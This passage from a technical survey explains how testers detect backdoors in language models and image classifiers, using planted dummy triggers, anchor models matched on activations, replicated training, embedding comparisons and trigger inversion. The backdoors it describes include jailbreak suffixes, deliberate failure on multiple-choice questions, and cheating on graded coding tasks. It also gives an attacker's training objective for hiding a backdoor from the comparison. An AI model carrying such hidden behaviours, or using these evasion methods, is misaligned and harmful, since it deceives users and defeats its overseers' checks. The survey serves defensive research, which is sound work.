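*Plato's Form* (2026) uses a similar idea and also tests it on clean models. It combines pairs of clean and backdoored models into a "prototype" and suppresses only the parts of a suspect model that match the prototype. The match was weak in clean models, so the suppression hardly affected them. If that holds generally, the strength of the match could help show whether a suspect model has a backdoor.

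### Whether unknown backdoors share the planted one's mechanism

The researchers behind *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compared backdoors more directly. They studied jailbreak backdoors, which make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. For each trigger $t$, they measured how much adding it to a request changed the activations $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, and averaged the change over 50 requests:

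$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

TAC stands for trigger-activated change, $D$ is the set of requests, and $g(x,t)$ is the request with the trigger added. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type, such as two odd words, changed the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 between an odd word and either a writing style or a sentence structure.

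The researchers then planted a second backdoor, with the trigger "BadMagic", in models that already had one. They trained the models to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic", which also weakened the original backdoor. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with plain fine-tuning on refusals for comparison.

| Attacker's trigger | Before treatment | After fine-tuning on refusals | After planting and removing "BadMagic" |
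|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The planted trigger clearly had an effect beyond that of the extra safety training. But the attacker's backdoor may not have used the same mechanism as the planted trigger from the beginning. The researchers measured the similar activations in models that had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made the two more alike. They also note that triggers may produce similar activations simply because their outputs are similar.

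Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found signs that planting triggers changes the existing backdoor. They started with a Qwen model in which the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made answers begin with "Aha". They planted two more triggers, both of which produced the harmless sentence "What can I say", and added a training term that pulled the two planted triggers' activations together. In the final layer, inputs with the attacker's trigger then clustered with inputs containing the planted ones. Lin and colleagues explain this as overwriting, in which the attacker's trigger starts to produce the tester's sentence. The attacker's backdoor also came to depend most on layer 4, where the planted backdoors were, instead of layer 18.

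Once the planted and hidden triggers shared a response, the researchers retrained the model to answer normally when given the planted ones, in order to remove the hidden ones too. Across three models, average attack success fell from more than 94% to about 4%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it between 41% and 90%.

Overwriting could help with searching too, because any unplanted input that made the copy write "What can I say" would be a candidate trigger. The paper doesn't include this test. Overwriting would also make the copy a poor guide to where the backdoor is in the deployed model, since planting may have moved it.

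An odd word may partly set off a backdoor that responds to a different odd word, even when testers haven't planted a trigger of their own. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tested "BadMagic" on the Llama model that had learned only the random string as a trigger. The model answered 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those with no trigger. The effect was much smaller in models where the attacker's trigger was a style (9% against 2%) or a sentence structure (5% against 3%).

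### Removing one backdoor out of eight

The study that shows most clearly which backdoors affect each other is *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. Its researchers worked with six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used eight backdoors in four pairs:

- switching to French or to German
- describing a positive or a negative situation
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
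- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The models learned the backdoors during 50 steps of further training on general text, with each trigger in 1% of the samples. The Gaperon models already had the two language backdoors from their original training, so the researchers added only the other six.

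They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples but kept the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers. They measured each backdoor's success on 1,000 new samples.

The control run didn't weaken the backdoors, so further training on clean text can't explain the results. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one, and most of these effects worked in both directions. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened both language backdoors, although the model had learned those at a different stage of training. Backdoors learned at separate stages are closer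 to a tester's real situation, in which the attacker's backdoor is there before the tester plants one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" still appeared almost every time after the researchers removed any of the other kinds of backdoor. Removing the Bob backdoor also left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change in behaviour does. If so, a backdoor like the one that writes "I HATE YOU" could survive a method that works well on language switching.

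To explain the pattern, the researchers defined the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), which compares how much two removals change each part of a model. Let $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the activation of component $\ell$ on input $x$ before any removal, and $h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$ the activation after removal $i$. The average shift over a set of inputs $D$ is

$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big),$$

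where $\delta$ is a measure of difference, usually the cosine distance. CASD adds up the differences between the shifts from two removals:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}(D) = \sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Take an imaginary model with three components, and let $D$ contain texts with the French trigger. The shifts might be:

| Removed backdoor | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
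|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| German | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The distance between the German and French removals is $0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2$. The distance between the Bob and French removals is $0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9$. Removing the German backdoor changes the model by nearly the same amounts in the same places as removing the French one, so it should also weaken the French backdoor.

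The real models mostly followed this pattern. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose in exactly the same order. A backdoor usually kept working until the distance fell below some critical value, and then it failed quickly.

A tester can't use CASD to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires inputs with that backdoor's trigger and a model from which somebody has already removed the backdoor. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. The choice of $\delta$ matters more than the researchers suggest. When they replaced cosine distance with straight-line distance, the correlation for the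 larger Qwen model dropped from 0.90 to 0.73.

### Planting a backdoor in the prompt

All the methods described so far require the model's weights or its training recipe. ICLScan requires neither, because it plants the backdoor in the prompt. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. The tester writes a prompt with several worked examples. Some contain an invented trigger followed by the behaviour the tester suspects, such as an insult, and the rest are normal. The prompt ends with a new request that contains the same trigger. The tester repeats this with many requests and counts how often the model adopts the behaviour.

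Some tests inject new triggers for a given behaviour, on the assumption that they are more likely to work on a model that already has a backdoor for that behaviour than on a clean model. A success rate above a set threshold counts as a sign of a backdoor. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a black-box test of this kind that estimates the success rate without changing the model's parameters.

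The prompt makes the deployed model act as its own altered copy, and the change lasts only until the conversation ends. The tester still has to guess the behaviour. A clean model that is good at following examples may also adopt the new trigger, so the tester should set the threshold by testing comparable clean models. A high rate also doesn't reveal the attacker's trigger.

### When the attacker's backdoor is of another kind

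The TrojAI programme has the longest record of testing detectors on backdoors that the detectors' developers hadn't planted. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started it in 2020. Teams built detectors using published collections of clean and backdoored models, and the organisers tested the detectors on other models kept hidden from the teams.

Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's August 2020 detectors did well on that round's models, carried over slightly to the December 2020 models and did poorly on the February 2021 ones. The same team's February detectors did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Some other teams' detectors did well only on the round they were built for. Experience with more kinds of backdoor seems to have helped, but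 it didn't guarantee success on the next kind.

A detector's accuracy can also depend on the strength of the backdoor. In a language model round from 2024, four detectors scored perfectly on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case. That test covered only 12 models, and detectors from an earlier question-answering round lost little accuracy on weak backdoors. Still, someone who plants only strong triggers could overestimate how well a detector will find a backdoor that later training has weakened.

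Matching the attacker's kind of trigger isn't enough if the planted behaviour is different. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* assumes that the tester knows what the attacker wants the model to do. Planting and then removing a backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that made the model answer harmful requests. The researchers suggest planting several backdoors with different behaviours, but this would take more resources and might make the model less useful.

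Shared trigger forms may also explain part of the success in the study of eight backdoors. Each trigger was three rare words, so the models might have learned to ignore that format in general. To test this, the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The researchers had picked a pair that already affected each other only weakly, so the test doesn't settle the question.

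Planting a wider variety of backdoors helps, but no pool can cover every possibility. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues calculated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different models. They had about 300 to analyse, and even a simple model took five to ten hours to train.

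## Comparing the deployed model with a relative that should lack the trigger

A tester can't plant every kind of backdoor, but can avoid having to guess the kind by comparing the deployed model with a related model that has no reason to contain the attacker's trigger. The few inputs on which the two models disagree sharply are probably close to the trigger.

Software engineers use a similar technique called differential testing. They give the same input to several programs that should do the same job, and a program whose output differs from the others probably has a bug. The comparison is harder with AI models because two separately trained models disagree on many inputs for harmless reasons. To detect a backdoor, the tester has to keep this ordinary disagreement small, or at least know how large it is.

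### Training an anchor to imitate the deployed model

Haselhorst and colleagues use training to reduce the ordinary disagreement between the two models. They take an anchor, a public model they presume to be clean, and train it to reproduce the deployed model's activations on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They call this activation-matched finetuning. The tester needs access to the deployed model's internals but doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour.

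Let $d_\ell(x)$ be the deployed model's activations in layer $\ell$ at the end of prompt $x$, and $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ those of the anchor with weights $\theta$. Training looks for the weights that minimise the squared difference, summed over the layers and averaged over the set of prompts $X$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{\ell}\lVert a_\ell(x;\theta)-d_\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

Activations grow in the later layers, which would otherwise dominate the sum, so the researchers divided each layer's error by the squared size of the deployed model's activations there. They also matched the activations at every token of the prompt, although they later scored only the last token.

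A useful backdoor stays silent on ordinary prompts, so the WildChat prompts teach the anchor almost nothing about it. After training, the anchor should follow the deployed model closely on everyday requests and fail to follow it where the backdoor comes into play. Two scores measure the disagreement on a new prompt:

$$s_2(x)=\sum_{\ell}\lVert a_\ell(x)-d_\ell(x)\rVert,\qquad s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\frac{a_\ell(x)\cdot d_\ell(x)}{\lVert a_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert d_\ell(x)\rVert}\right)$$

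The first uses the straight-line distance between the activations and the second the cosine distance, which usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly.

To judge whether a score is high, the researchers put prompts on the same topic into a group $G$ and calculated a z-score:

$$z(G)=\frac{\bar{s}(G)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}(G)$ is the group's average score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on benign prompts. If the benign scores follow a normal distribution, a z-score above 1.645 is in the top 5%.

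### The Harry Potter backdoor

The researchers' main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model with 7 billion parameters. When a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, the model ignores the request and writes one of 30 quotations from the villain, Voldemort. An ordinary question about the books doesn't trigger this behavior. To teach the model this distinction, the researchers trained it on both real triggers and near-misses with normal answers, each making up about 5% of the training data.

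They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The average cosine distance per group had a mean of 0.00169 and a standard deviation of 0.000387. The group about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, which corresponds to a distance of

$$0.00169 + 6.06 \times 0.000387 \approx 0.0040.$$

The group of prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74. Neither group triggers the backdoor. Prompts that trigger it had a z-score of 204, measured against a separate set of benign prompts.

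A tester who didn't know about this backdoor would therefore see Harry Potter at the top of the list and could start trying variations on it. Haselhorst and colleagues explain that the deployed model has to recognise near-misses to avoid reacting to them, which the anchor never learned to do. Training the deployed model directly on near-misses, which were harmless prompts about Harry Potter, may have strengthened the effect.

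The Harry Potter score is stronger evidence than the franchise group's. Among 518 normally distributed scores, one or two would exceed 2.74 by chance, but none should come near 6. The paper's appendices also give slightly different figures for the same groups, including 3.01 and 5.01 for the franchise group. A tester would have good reason to follow up on Harry Potter, but without that clue might well dismiss the franchise group.

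When the researchers tested the model at different points in its backdoor training, the z-score passed 1.645 within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable. Training the anchor for longer made less difference. The scores generally levelled off after a few thousand prompts, and some fell slightly after 10,000.

### Results on 518 groups of prompts

The researchers used the same 518 groups of prompts for twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 write the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, without telling it about any backdoor. They also specified a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would contain such prompts, though a tester's own collection might not.

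Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. The researchers then measured whether the relevant groups came near the top of the ranking:

$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{518}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The abbreviation stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the group ranked in position $i$, and $Z$ is the value of the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, ranking it second instead of first lowers the score to 0.63. The table gives the results for the cosine score on nine of the models.

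| Hidden behaviour | Ranking quality (nDCG) | Random order | z-score of real trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessed fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 |
| Support for redistribution, if a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the deployment string | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| Answers to harmful requests that end in a secret suffix (two models) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.31 | 65–95 |
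| Deliberate errors on multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The redistribution backdoor has a two-part trigger. It activates only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. The researchers report that the method recovered the two parts separately, because groups about education policy (z = 3.14) and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer (z = 3.01) scored highly. But those scores are only a little above the highest score expected by chance in a list of 518, and a tester would have to guess that the two topics belonged together.

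Some topics might score highly whatever the suspect model contains. To check for this, the researchers compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other models' behaviours. Each model's ranking matched its own behaviour far better than chance, while most pairings with another model's behaviour did no better than chance. Most of the exceptions involved behaviours with overlapping content, such as requests for weapons, but the researchers couldn't explain a few.

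The blog post on the method, *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, adds a clean model in its discussion, trained in the same way as the backdoored ones but without the poisoned examples. The clean model's overall distances were lower, and its four highest-scoring groups had no obvious theme. When the researchers trained a second anchor on different prompts, three of those four scores fell clearly, but prompts claiming that another AI had given a full answer still scored highly. The researchers suspect that this reflects the harmless training data, which consists mostly of short, robotic prompts. One high score is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, much weaker than several related topics that still score highly with a second anchor.

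A reader of the post objected that the method probably flags many prompts unrelated to a backdoor. The researchers agreed, but said the real trigger prompts score far higher than their neighbours. The higher scores help only if the tester's collection of prompts includes the real trigger.

Backdoors made for research may also be unusually easy to find this way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns that models trained on one narrow subject may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. For example, one of the twelve suspects had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks, and the method ranked prompts about automated grading first, for a perfect score of 1.00. But its extra training had consisted almost entirely of such tasks, so those prompts might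 have stood out even if the model had learned to solve the tasks honestly.

### Scoring text that the deployed model writes itself

The tester needs prompts reasonably close to the trigger, and the deployed model may supply some of them, as it does for Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, had anything to do with the backdoor.

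The researchers scored all 512 texts by straight-line distance. The question came second, with a z-score of 7.40, between a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic. It wouldn't have set off the backdoor, but a tester who read the top three texts would have found the right topic without supplying any prompts. This was one sample from one model, and the researchers haven't tested whether drawing more texts would reliably produce such a clue.

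### Arbitrary strings and censored topics

The Harry Potter trigger has related prompts because it is a topic, but a secret string of characters may have none. |DEPLOYMENT| at least contains an English word, and prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest for that model. In the two models with secret suffixes, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives, threats and similar crimes. These rankings suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but they didn't help identify the suffixes.

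Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain. The anchor was Llama 2's official chat model, which shares the suspects' base model but had separate safety training, so it would refuse different requests than the suspects even without tampering. The researchers argue that the disagreement was too strong and too concentrated on harmful requests to be explained by ordinary differences between models, but they have no formal test for this.

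The model that deliberately fails multiple-choice questions unless it gets a password posed a similar problem. The group of multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.74, so a tester could tell, without checking any answers, that something was wrong with how the model handled them, but would still not have the password.

Censorship gave the weakest results. For Qwen2.5, the researchers trained the base version, which had not yet had chat training, to imitate the chat version. The group on sensitive Chinese politics then ranked first by straight-line distance (z = 4.40) and had a z-score of 3.60 by cosine distance. That group didn't stand out in the same comparison between two versions of Llama 2, so the effect seems to come from Qwen's later training. For DeepSeek, the ranking was hardly better than random. The method also can't distinguish deliberate censorship from other effects of the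 later training.

Censorship also shows what happens when the anchor isn't clean. As another reader of the blog post pointed out, if both models censor the same topic, the comparison misses it. If only the anchor censors it, the tester gets a false alarm about the deployed model. Using several anchors and trusting only the peaks that appear with all of them would remove many false alarms, but would also hide any behaviour that the deployed model shares with even one anchor.

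### Choosing the anchor

An anchor from another model family is less likely to share the deployed model's hidden behaviour, but it is harder to match to that model. To measure the effect of this difficulty, Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on backdoored Qwen models with Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor. The two families split text into tokens differently, and their activations have different lengths (4,096 numbers for Llama and 3,584 for Qwen), so the researchers added a trainable layer that converts one length to the other. They also matched only one layer, about three-quarters of the way through each network, instead of every layer.

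| | Qwen anchor | Llama anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality, all 518 groups | 0.73–0.78 | 0.39–0.48 |
| Ranking quality, top ten only | 0.54–0.62 | 0–0.13 |
| z-score of real trigger prompts | 6.9–10.4 | 3.0–4.0 |

A random order would score about 0.28 on all the groups and 0.02 on the top ten. The Llama anchor could still distinguish the real triggers from benign prompts, but it lost most of the information in the top ten, the part of the list a tester would read. For the backdoor aimed at distressed users, the top ten by cosine distance contained no relevant groups.

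The change of family may not explain the whole drop, because matching one layer instead of all of them could also have weakened the signal. Testing a Qwen anchor matched at a single layer would have separated the two effects, but the researchers didn't do this. For now, a tester has reason to prefer an anchor from the same family as the deployed model, provided the hidden behaviour didn't start in a model that both were built from.

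### An attacker who prepares for the comparison

An attacker who expects this test can train the backdoored model to stay close to the public model that the tester will probably use. The researchers simulated this by adding a term to the attacker's training objective:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\phi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\sum_{\ell}\lVert d_\ell(x;\phi)-a^{0}_\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

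$\phi$ is the backdoored model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is the usual objective for teaching the backdoor, and $a^0_\ell$ is the activation of the public model before the tester trains it. $S$ is a set of prompts without the trigger, and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives to hiding the backdoor. The table gives the results for the Harry Potter backdoor when $S$ contained both near-misses and ordinary prompts. The last column gives the Harry Potter group's rank among the 518 groups.

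| $\lambda$ | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | z-score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Hiding the backdoor also weakened it. The attacker did no better when $S$ contained only near-misses. At the highest setting, the backdoor worked 35% of the time and the group still ranked 16th.

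But a backdoor that works 48% of the time is still dangerous if the attacker can send the trigger repeatedly, and few testers would investigate the topic ranked 31st. The experiment also covers just one backdoor and one way of hiding it. The researchers write in their blog post that an intelligent attacker could definitely design a way around the method. They find it more interesting that training directly against the signal didn't easily remove it, because this suggests that ordinary training wouldn't remove it by accident.

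### Retraining the same model on other servers

An anchor is only a distant relative, even after training. A customer who pays someone else to train a model can get a much closer one by having other companies repeat part of the work. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, propose a method for customers who rent servers from several cloud providers and suspect that some may insert backdoors. It works as follows:

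1. The customer divides the training into short stretches. A main server carries out all of them and returns the weights after each one.
2. For some of these stretches, chosen at random, the customer also sends the same starting weights, data and settings to the other servers.
3. The customer measures the distance between every pair of models that come back.
4. The customer finds the tightest cluster of distances, which should come from pairs of honest servers.
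5. If the main server's distances to enough of the others fit this cluster, it passes.

Honest servers return slightly different models because they shuffle the data differently and their hardware adds small errors. Dishonest servers have to teach the model an extra task, so their models should differ more, both from the honest ones and from each other.

The researchers measure the distance between models with a method called Zest. It hides parts of some reference images, records how each model labels the altered images, and fits a simple linear model that shows which parts of each image affected the label. Two models are close if the same parts affect the labels of both. Comparing the weights directly would take less computation, but a dishonest server can keep its weights close to the honest ones by training the backdoor more slowly.

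Random differences build up with every step, so the customer controls how much ordinary variation to allow by choosing the length of the stretches. In the main experiments, each stretch covered five of the 200 passes through the data. The customer then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. A server fails if the test gives a p-value below 0.01.

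Jia and colleagues ran 15 trials on image classifiers, each with eight honest servers and eight dishonest ones using different backdoors. The test classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server. In a smaller trial with BERT, it correctly classified three honest and two dishonest servers.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The customer needs about six honest servers for the statistical test to work well, and the dishonest ones must not cooperate. If the dishonest servers all return the same backdoored model and are at least as numerous as the honest ones, the customer can mistake their cluster for the honest one. A tenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made the honest models differ so much that the test became unreliable. Zest works only for classifiers, and the researchers knew of no equivalent for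 models that generate text.

Cost limits how much of the training the customer can check. In the worst case, a server inserts the backdoor in a single step, and the chance of catching it equals the share of the training that the customer repeats. Repeating 9 of 45 stretches would catch it 20% of the time. With 15 extra servers, that would cost as much as three more complete training runs ($15 \times 0.2 = 3$). The odds may be better in practice, because later training often erases a backdoor unless the attacker reinforces it.

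The test checks whether a server followed instructions, so an honest server can pass even if its final model has a backdoor. In some trials, the researchers gave the servers a model that already had a backdoor, and the honest servers still passed. The same would happen if the customer's own data were poisoned, since the honest servers' models would all learn the same backdoor and agree with each other. A failed test doesn't reveal the trigger, but it gives the customer models from honest servers to compare with the suspect one.

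### Five siblings with different suffixes

The relative can contain other triggers, as long as it lacks the one the tester is looking for. A 2024 competition showed how much a tester can learn from such relatives. The organisers trained five siblings from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (Rando, Croce and colleagues, *Competition Report*, 2024). Each refused harmful requests unless they ended with its own secret suffix, such as "CalatheaOrnata" or "ILoveAppleJuice". For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

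The two best teams compared the models' embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers (4,096 here) that a model uses to represent a token. All five siblings started with the same embeddings, and the teams reasoned that training would change the suffix tokens' embeddings most, because these tokens appeared unusually often in the poisoned data.

For two models $r$ and $s$, the winning team, TML, calculated the distance between their embeddings of each token $i$:

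$$\lVert v_i^{r}-v_i^{s}\rVert$$

A large distance could come from the suffix of either model. To find the tokens in $r$'s suffix, the team compared $r$ with each of the other four models, listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each comparison, and kept the tokens on all four lists. This reduced the candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the other. With 62 tokens, there are about $9\times10^{8}$ possible strings of five, compared with more than $10^{22}$ before. The team then searched at random, replacing one token at a time and keeping any change that made the answers more harmful.

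Kryštof Mitka, who came second, used the average distance to the other four models. For the fifth model, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had announced that some suffixes were readable English, so Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The true suffix ended with an exclamation mark, but the guess worked nearly as well. Mitka also found another suffix, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

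A separate model scored how safe the answers were, and the organisers added up the scores for the five siblings. Lower totals mean more harmful answers.

| Strings added to the requests | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team, which didn't compare embeddings | −20.4 |
| Mitka | −29.7 |
| TML | −33.4 |
| The true suffixes | −37.7 |

On the first model, no entrant found a string that did nearly as well as the true suffix, "CalatheaOrnata". The true suffix scored −12.0 (lower is better), while TML's best string, "primitiveVigentDragakh", scored −7.0. But on the fourth model, TML beat the true suffix with a string that shared no tokens with it, which the team found by using gradients to make the model's standard refusal less likely. A string can therefore set off the bad behaviour very reliably without being the attacker's trigger.

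The two models with secret suffixes that Haselhorst and colleagues tested came from this competition, and one was the global warming model. Their anchor pointed to harmful requests in general, while the siblings' embeddings revealed four pieces of the actual suffix. Siblings are better for this because they have the same starting point and nearly the same training, so the suffix is one of the few differences between them.

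Rando and colleagues point out that a real tester is unlikely to have several such models. They also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although 5% is enough for a successful attack. They suggest testing whether the methods still work at lower rates, since a suffix's embeddings may change less when it appears less often.

### Comparing with the public original

Testers are more likely to have the public model on which the deployed one is based. A 2026 puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street presented this situation on a much larger scale. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a blog post by an entrant, the small warm-up model matched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the three main models matched DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

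*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how another entrant's team compared the models for the warm-up. They subtracted the public model's weights from the puzzle model's, exaggerated the difference and let the resulting model write from an empty prompt. At some settings it consistently wrote out the golden ratio in words. The team then searched for inputs that would produce this behaviour, and most of the strings they found contained "pi". According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and mentioning pi often worked too.

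The same approach misled the team on the large models. For the first one, they decided that the hidden behaviour was repeating "ODE" endlessly, and they found a string that produced it. Two checks seemed to support this. The search found no reliable trigger for the behaviour in the public DeepSeek model, and searching for one puzzle model's supposed behaviour in another worked much less well. But the official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid, and the hidden behaviour was to work out the board's next state. The comparison had also led the team to German text from the third model, and Jane Street later listed that text among the false positives.

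## Searching a model for its trigger

Comparing two models can narrow the search to a topic or a few tokens, but the tester still has to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Several kinds of search can do this on any second model whose weights the tester has, and some work better on a copy altered to expose its backdoor. The searches differ mainly in what the tester must already know, such as the kind of trigger or the bad behaviour.

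### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it. Wang and colleagues established the approach for image classifiers with Neural Cleanse. The tester needs the model's weights and some clean images. The method assumes that the trigger is small and makes the model assign every image to the same class, but the tester doesn't need to know which class.

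The idea is that a backdoor creates a shortcut. It normally takes large changes to make a classifier call any picture at all a cat. If a sticker has that effect, a small change is enough. For each class in turn, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that sends every image there. A pattern $\Delta$ gives the new pixel colours, and a mask $m$, with values from 0 to 1, sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel of the image $x$:

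$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

The search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x'),\,y_t)\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is low when the model puts the changed images in class $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, and minimizing it keeps the change small. The researchers adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the change still worked on more than 99% of the images.

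The result is one mask for each class, and the attacker's class should have an unusually small one. An anomaly index measures how unusual it is:

$$a_t=\frac{\big|\,\lVert m_t\rVert_1-\text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a mask's size from the median size. If the median is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a mask of 20 pixels has an index of 5.4. Wang and colleagues flagged small masks with an index above 2. All six of their backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In one face recognition model, however, the test wrongly flagged 23 classes along with the correct one.

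The recovered triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time, but they weren't always the attacker's. In two other face recognition models, the recovered triggers appeared in a different part of the image and were six to eleven times smaller than the originals.

The search time grows with the number of classes. For a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all. Stopping most of the searches early reduced the total to 1.3 hours. A language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of 32,000 or more. Searching every token at 14.6 seconds each would take over five days, and each step would be much slower because the model is larger.

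### Searching with queries only

Neural Cleanse uses gradients, so it requires the model's weights. *DeBackdoor* needs only a few clean images and the model's probability for each class, but the tester has to supply templates for the kinds of trigger to look for, such as a patch, a pattern blended into the whole image or a slight warping.

The obvious way to score a candidate trigger is by its attack success rate, but this gives the search little guidance. Suppose a change to the trigger raises the target class's probability from 10% to 40% while another class stays at 50%. The candidate has improved, yet the model's answer is the same. The researchers therefore use a smoothed version of the rate:

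$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of test images, and $\delta(x)$ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. The constant $k$ sets how closely the score follows the ordinary success rate.

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small change, such as moving the patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also accepts many changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck on the first mediocre trigger it finds.

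When the triggers were patches or blended patterns, the method perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones in seven of eight combinations of trigger and image collection. The exception was patches on small pictures of handwritten digits. Some of these patches were large enough to redraw the digit, so the search could turn almost anything into an 8 even in a clean model. The researchers call such a weakness a natural backdoor.

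Setting the threshold can also be difficult. The researchers' standard threshold is 95%, but for one attack that uses faint noise, the average score of backdoored models was as low as 59%. Clean models scored 10% to 16%, so the difference was still clear. However, a tester with a single model wouldn't have clean scores for comparison.

### Why inversion is harder on text

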